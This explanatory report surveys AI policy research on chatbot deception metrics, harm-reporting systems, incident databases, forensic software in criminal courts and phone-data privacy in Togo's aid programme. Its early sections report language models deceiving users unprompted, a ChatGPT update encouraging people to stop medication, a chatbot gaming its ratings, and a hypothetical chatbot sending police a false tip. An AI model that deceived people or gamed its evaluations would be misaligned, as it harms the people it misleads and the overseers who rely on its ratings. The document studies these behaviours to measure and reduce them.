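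Many philosophers say that deception must be intentional, but this definition can also count an honest mistake as deception. That may help regulators, since intent is hard to prove. The researchers asked 50 people to rate how deceptive conversations were. The measure combining outcomes and beliefs correlated with these ratings at 0.70 for house sales, but only 0.37 for nutrition advice. The correlation for GPT-4's judgements was at most 0.19, though the researchers' measure had an advantage because they had fitted it by regression.

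Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turned the idea into a test for chatbots. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(distance of final beliefs from the truth − distance of initial beliefs from the truth) / number of speaker's turns

If there is no garage, and two replies raise the buyer's belief that there is one from 50% to 90%, the distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9, or 0.2 per reply. The researchers add this up over all the relevant facts and rescale the total to a 0–1 range. This measure matched human ratings of 60 conversations better than a count of deceptive statements did, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.67.

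The researchers tested eight language models in the roles of house sellers, nutritionists, charity fundraisers and bargainers, and report deception in about 26% of turns even without instructions to deceive. Companies' usual training for helpfulness and safety had mixed effects. It cut a small Llama model's misalignment score from 0.44 to 0.13 in nutrition advice, but raised a larger one's from 0.20 to 0.67 in house sales.

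The researchers then used the measure as a penalty when training an AI house seller with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score.

| House seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on filtered example conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Best reinforcement learning result | 0.40 | 0.11 |

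The best result was a deception score 77.6% lower than that of Meta's version. Abdulhai and colleagues call the loss of task performance insignificant, but reward fell by about a quarter, which a company might consider significant. Using filtered examples reduced deception less, but with almost no loss of performance. Asking for honesty was unreliable, since a larger Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75.

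The training covered only one task, and language models both played the buyer and estimated what the buyer believed. The researchers used the same measure to train and grade the seller. In the booking experiment, a chatbot under similar supervision learned a subtler way to get good ratings. A company should test a model like this on human buyers before relying on it.

A safety team also has to choose which rules its training should enforce. Christian Ikeokwu's 2024 talk may have been about this. CITRIS's notice, *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium*, lists safety "meta-principles" for generative AI as a topic. It doesn't name the speaker, but the other five topics fit the other five fellows. "Meta-principles" suggests principles for choosing or judging more specific rules, but the notice doesn't define the term or give examples.

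### From complaints to evidence

Tests before release cover only situations that testers anticipated. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this informal reporting worked partly by luck, because the problem affected many kinds of users and made for entertaining posts. National magazines also covered Reddit users' accounts of people who developed spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI made no comparable response at the time.

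Jessica Dai, a 2024 fellow, and her co-authors propose that each AI product have a permanent system for reporting bad experiences. An administrator would combine the reports, and certain patterns would trigger action. A company that runs its own system can fix problems quickly but may ignore inconvenient ones. An outside body can put pressure on the company through the law or the press but knows much less about the product. A hospital that collects doctors' complaints about AI note-taking software falls between the two, since it can change how staff use the software and push the supplier to improve it.

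Combining the reports is essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the complaints as a whole. By contrast, health officials search the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several this way.

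*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The test checks whether a group's share of the reports of harm is more than β times its share of the system's users, where the administrator chooses β.

Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but files 35 of the first 100 reports. If all groups are harmed at the same rate and are equally likely to report it, we would expect 20 reports from this group, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The observed 35 is 3.75 standard deviations higher, which looks like strong evidence of harm. But if the group is twice as likely as everyone else to report harm, its expected share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33 reports, so 35 is no longer evidence that it is harmed more.

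Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a group files at most b times the average number of reports per actual harm. If the test shows that a group is over-represented by a factor of β, the group suffers harm at least β/b times as often as the average user. With a β of 1.75 and a b of 1.25, that is 1.4 times as often. Researchers cannot determine b from the reports alone, but a survey that included people who had not complained would help.

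An administrator who checks after every report also has many chances to be misled by luck. The simplest version of the test therefore flags a group only when its number of reports reaches

t·β·μ + C·√(2.07·t·ln(N·(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here t is the number of reports so far, μ is the group's share of users, N is the number of groups and α is the accepted risk of ever flagging a group wrongly. In the approximate form of the test, C is √(βμ(1 − βμ)). In the illustration, with equal reporting, a β of 1 and an α of 10%, the threshold after 100 reports is 34.8, which the group just passes with 35 reports. If the administrator is watching 29 groups, the threshold rises to 38.2 and 35 reports are not enough.

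Dai and colleagues tried their method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. Three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports. The 69th report arrived in late March 2021, before medical researchers confirmed the pattern in later studies. The method also identified groups known to face discrimination in mortgage lending.

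This test used historical data, though, and the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had national vaccination figures to estimate each group's share. An outside body collecting complaints about a chatbot would need to know who uses it, and the company may be the only one with that information.

### Collecting AI incidents

CITRIS Policy Lab's account of Han's 2025 talk on finding AI incidents includes no recommendations, but existing collections of incidents show why the subject matters.

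Most of these collections depend on the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers headlines from around the world. Dai and colleagues observe that such collections typically hold news events about any AI system, with a focus on misuse. Analysts can count these events by type but cannot learn much about how a particular product fails. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the case is unlikely to make the news, and the person may not know that software was involved.

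*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Its dataset records the harm and how it happened, but not whether the report came through a regulator, a journalist, a platform or a school. It also does not fully identify who was harmed. The researchers recommend adding both, which would help governments see which channels find the most harm and which people they miss.

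Laws could also create channels for reporting harm. The EU AI Act has a chapter on monitoring products after release, and Dai and colleagues cite Articles 85 and 87 as provisions on reports from individuals. In the US, President Biden ordered the health department to set up a central store of incidents, but the order is no longer in force. In the June 2026 version of their proposal, Dai and colleagues still described such policies as high-level and knew of no public system in mainstream use that combined individual reports about an AI product in the way they recommend.

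Even a good public reporting system would miss some incidents. Suppose a company is testing a chatbot that can use websites, and the chatbot sends the police a false tip about a crime.

The chatbot is not serving a customer, so no customer can complain. The police have the tip, but may be unable to tell that an AI wrote it. A news-based database can record the incident only if someone makes it public, and Dai's test needs many reports. The company may be the only organisation with records that link the tip to its chatbot. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would help only if companies also had to search their own records for incidents.

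## Protecting people affected by AI in courts, aid and public services

People can stop using a chatbot they dislike, but they cannot opt out when police arrest them after a computer match or a government refuses them emergency cash because of their phone records. People in that position need contestability, the practical ability to challenge the decision themselves or through an advocate. The fullest evidence on this comes from two fellows in the Hub's first year. Angela Jin interviewed lawyers who challenge software in American criminal cases, and Zoe Kahn interviewed villagers in Togo, where the government had used phone records to decide who was poor enough for aid.

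### How software turns DNA into evidence

Jin and Salehi interviewed 13 public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, and four specialists who help defenders. The interviews covered computational forensic software, which produces or interprets evidence in criminal cases. Examples include facial recognition, gunshot detection and probabilistic genotyping, which laboratories use when a DNA sample is too complex to interpret by hand, such as one with tiny, degraded traces from several people.

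An analyst enters the crime scene sample and a comparison profile, usually the defendant's. The analyst also estimates how many people contributed to the mixture and chooses two hypotheses. H₁ might be that the DNA came from the defendant and two unknown people, and H₂ that it came from three unknown people. The software then calculates

likelihood ratio = Pr(DNA evidence, if H₁ is true) / Pr(DNA evidence, if H₂ is true)

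A ratio of 10,000 means the evidence is 10,000 times as probable if the defendant contributed as if they did not. It does not mean the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the defendant contributed. In a hypothetical case, any of 100,000 people could have left the DNA and nothing else points to the defendant. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, and multiplying by 10,000 raises them to about 1 to 10, a probability of roughly 9%.

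Real ratios can be far larger. One interviewee mentioned 800 octillion, which jurors hear as certainty. At that size the starting odds hardly matter, but the ratio's reliability still depends on the software and the analyst's choices. Laboratories often ran only the prosecution's hypotheses, and defenders usually could not run the software themselves. A defender might want to test a hypothesis in which the defendant's sibling also contributed DNA, which could change the ratio a great deal because siblings share much of their DNA.

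### What stops a defender from challenging it

Jin and Salehi group the obstacles into three kinds: the practices of the people who make and use the software, the uncritical attitudes of judges and jurors, and a shortage of experts.

Police and laboratory practices can keep a defender from learning that there is software to challenge. DNA reports did not always name the program, and several interviewees believed police had hidden their use of facial recognition. Even when police admit using it, they often call the result an investigative lead. An officer picks a face from the software's list of candidates, and a detective shows a witness that photograph with five others. If the witness picks it, the police make an arrest. At trial, the prosecutor presents only the witness's identification. Judges hold admissibility hearings only on evidence that a party wants to present at trial, so the defender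 cannot use one to challenge the software's match. One defender had asked judges to extend these hearings to leads, and most refused.

Defenders who knew about the software often found that the records they needed did not exist. One company had no bug reports. Some police officers were required to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. One defender had seen no big-city tests of a widely used gunshot detector, though tall buildings and traffic might interfere with it. Companies also withheld information as trade secrets. One made outside experts sign agreements that, read strictly, barred them from telling a court about a flaw without the company's permission. Some laboratories told prosecutors when a defender asked for a new test, which could reveal the defence's strategy.

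Judges and jurors were also hard to persuade because, interviewees said, many regard machines as objective and DNA as infallible. Some judges admitted results from probabilistic genotyping software because they trusted older DNA tests. Those tests are reliable for a large, clean sample from one person, but scientists still dispute how well the newer software handles complex mixtures. The two sides can also disagree about error rates. For example, if facial recognition returns ten faces and one is the right person, the other nine may or may not count as errors.

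A good expert witness can explain all this, but many experts work for the software companies or for government. In one defender's area, experts had to wait until a case ended to be paid. Interviewees from better-funded offices said that staff experts made a great difference, but most offices cannot afford them.

A defender who overcomes these obstacles may still not get a ruling. Interviewees described cases in which a judge granted them access to the software or a chance to contest it, and then the prosecutor or the company withdrew the evidence, or the prosecutor offered a better plea deal. A defender has to do what is best for the client, which usually means accepting. No expert then testifies about the software and no judge rules on it, so the laboratory can go on using it and the next defender has to start again. If prosecutors withdraw evidence when they expect to lose a challenge,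 the remaining rulings may make the software look more reliable than it is.

The interviews show that this happens, and Jin and Salehi note that journalists have documented similar cases, but 17 people are too few to show how often. The researchers did not interview prosecutors, judges, laboratory staff or developers, and a prosecutor might withdraw evidence for an innocent reason, such as having enough without it. Their main recommendation does not depend on how often this happens. They want independent experts to test forensic software before anyone uses it in a criminal case, so that the first defender to encounter it does not have to test it.

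### Proposed rules for AI evidence

Audrey Mitchell, a law student and 2025 fellow, spoke about safeguards for AI in legal proceedings. CITRIS Policy Lab does not list them, but a committee of federal judges and lawyers was already considering one such safeguard, a new Federal Rule of Evidence 707.

Under the existing Rule 702, a party that calls an expert witness must show that the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. This requirement covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to AI output that a party presents without an expert.

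The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a mixed response. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already arising, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. But the committee did not put this version forward, and in June its parent committee sent the rule back for more study, according to the timeline in Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

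According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule was more than three years away at the earliest. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed the rule, as the advocacy group LCJ noted in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

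The draft's explanatory note would help defenders. Under it, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in conditions like those of the case, whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can access it, and what records it keeps. Jin's interviewees had trouble with all of these. But the rule itself would solve few of their problems. Rule 702 already applies when a laboratory analyst testifies as an expert, and a facial recognition lead never becomes trial evidence. The federal rules also do not bind state courts, which hear most criminal cases.

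The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, according to the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin would apply the hearsay rule, which normally bars witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, and use its exceptions to decide which AI statements a jury may hear. Furman's committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because courts routinely exclude the words of people whom lawyers cannot question. It is less clear that exceptions written for human speakers would identify reliable software.

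The committee also has a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party that calls a recording fake would need evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with the issue.

### Who should not see the records?

Togo launched Novissi, a cash aid programme, during the Covid-19 pandemic. People in the 200 poorest cantons (roughly like counties) could register on a basic mobile phone. Software estimated how poor each applicant was from their phone metadata, which covers calls, texts, locations and mobile money payments but not the content of conversations. Successful applicants received money on their phones immediately, and the others got a rejection by text.

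In *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), Kahn, Pere and colleagues asked 32 people in rural Togo about privacy, out of 124 they interviewed for a wider project. The villagers worried mainly about their spouses and neighbours. Researchers who study aid programmes mostly worry that governments or companies may identify people from supposedly anonymous records, use data without consent, or turn an aid system into a tool for tracking dissidents.

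| Concern | What people wanted to keep private in general (32 asked) | Phone records (15 of the 32 asked) |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 14 | 4 |
| Jealousy | 9 | 6 |
| Loss of autonomy | 6 | 11 |

Hard times brought shame, and one woman whose family had gone three days without food told only her brother-in-law. Some people feared that their success would make a neighbour jealous enough to use witchcraft against them. Autonomy mostly meant control of money within a marriage. One woman hid her profits because her husband would spend them on drink and beat her.

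Many of the same people did not mind the government having this information, because it was far away, could not gossip about them or envy them, and might send help. Only one man described a fear like the experts', saying that a person with a phone has "nowhere to hide".

Kahn's team read 13 of the villagers four invented scenarios about what a government might do. All 13 opposed using phone records to force poor people to work or to punish people for not practising a religion. They accepted using the records to give cash to the poorest, but ten raised doubts about accuracy. For example, someone holding another person's money in a mobile account might look richer than they were.

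Interviews with 32 people from three villages, none of whom had gone beyond middle school, can reveal a harm that designers have overlooked, but they cannot show how common it is. The interviewers did not ask directly about shame or jealousy, so the other 18 people may have felt shame without mentioning it. Local development committees helped recruit participants, many interviews took place in public, and people often assumed at first that the researchers worked for Novissi. Kahn and colleagues think this may explain why so many talked about money and saw the government as a source of help. It may also have discouraged criticism of the government, so the study is stronger evidence that people fear their neighbours than that they trust the state.

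The findings still matter for design, because a remedy for one worry can make the other worse. Experts who fear central power sometimes propose giving communities control of their own data. If that means handing the records to a village elder, it exposes people to those they want to hide from. Differential privacy would not stop a husband from reading the message about his wife's payment on a shared phone. Kahn and colleagues suggest combining strict limits on local access with sunset clauses, which end data collection and use after a set time, and designing phone menus that do not reveal who receives aid.

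### When the state uses the records against people

Zhouyan Liu's work on surveillance and protest explains why experts worry about a distant government even when villagers do not. A police force strong enough to suppress protest can also overthrow the ruler. Rulers without elections or a free press also struggle to learn what people are unhappy about. In the interview with ExecutiveBiz, Liu argues that digital records of what people say, buy and visit supply that information, and that a government can combine them with informal control through local institutions instead of relying on a large formal police force.

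Liu gives no data in the interview. An obvious objection is that whoever runs the surveillance system also gains power and might threaten the ruler just as a police chief would. But if Liu is right about local control, the villagers' distinction between the government and their neighbours is less secure than it seems, because a government that acts through local people may share what it knows with them.

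### Social services, disaster relief and consultation

The CITRIS Policy Lab reports that Ezinne Nwankwo, a 2025 fellow, gave guidance on the responsible use of data-driven tools in social services, but it doesn't describe the guidance. Jin and Salehi cite research that shows why staff might need guidance. In child welfare and housing services, workers who questioned the software's output had less time for other cases, and administrators accused some of them of disagreeing with it too often. Having staff make the final decision gives clients little protection if staff get into trouble for overruling the software.

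One 2024 fellow, probably Ritwik Gupta, spoke on using computer vision (software that interprets images) in humanitarian aid and disaster response. The notice for the *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium* gives no findings. Such software can compare satellite pictures from before and after a flood to find damaged buildings. A family whose house it misses faces much the same problem as a wrongly rejected applicant in Togo, and may not know that a computer made the assessment.

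Agencies could learn about such errors by consulting the people affected. Laura Pathak spoke in 2025 about how to consult them meaningfully, though CITRIS Policy Lab's account does not describe her strategies. Kahn's fieldwork shows how easily a consultation can fail. In the first telephone interviews, people struggled to answer because they did not know what phone records contained, and some thought the company recorded their conversations. After the team made picture cards to explain the data, people understood the records but could not imagine good or bad uses for them. The interviews worked only when the researchers began with what people wanted to hide, and from whom. An agency that had stopped after the first round might have concluded that villagers had no privacy concerns.

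### What an agency should do, and what it costs

Before using a system, an agency should have independent experts test it in local conditions. A gunshot detector should be tested on the city's own streets, and DNA software on mixtures as complex as those in real cases. The agency should also explain the data to people who will be affected, ask them what could hurt them, and set a date for deleting the records.

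While the system is in use, the agency should tell people, or their lawyers, when software contributed to a decision, even if it only supplied a lead. It should keep all the results, not just the first few. As one of Jin's interviewees suggested, laboratories should test more than the prosecution's hypotheses, so that defenders do not have to reveal their strategy by asking for other tests. Aid agencies should prevent neighbours and relatives from seeing people's results.

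Afterwards, people need a way to correct mistakes, and the agency should look for patterns in their complaints. Courts could also require prosecutors to record when and why they withdraw contested software evidence. Jin and Salehi do not propose this, but defenders in later cases could use the records to begin their own challenges.

The main objection is that agencies and advocates lack the time and money for this. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended caseload. In New Orleans, some defenders had about seven minutes per client. Kahn's main fieldwork took seven weeks after two rounds of pilot interviews, and a government trying to feed people in a pandemic cannot always wait that long.

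Some of the steps, however, cost very little, such as naming the software in a report, saving the whole list of candidates and rewording a text message. Testing is expensive, but agencies can share much of the cost. One developer of DNA software says that 80% of certified American laboratories use its product, are preparing to use it or have bought it. A single independent study, with smaller local checks, could therefore serve most of the country and would cost far less than having each defender hire an expert. In an emergency, an agency could pay people first and consult them while the programme runs, provided it can correct wrongful refusals quickly. Acting first is harder to justify with evidence that could send someone to prison.
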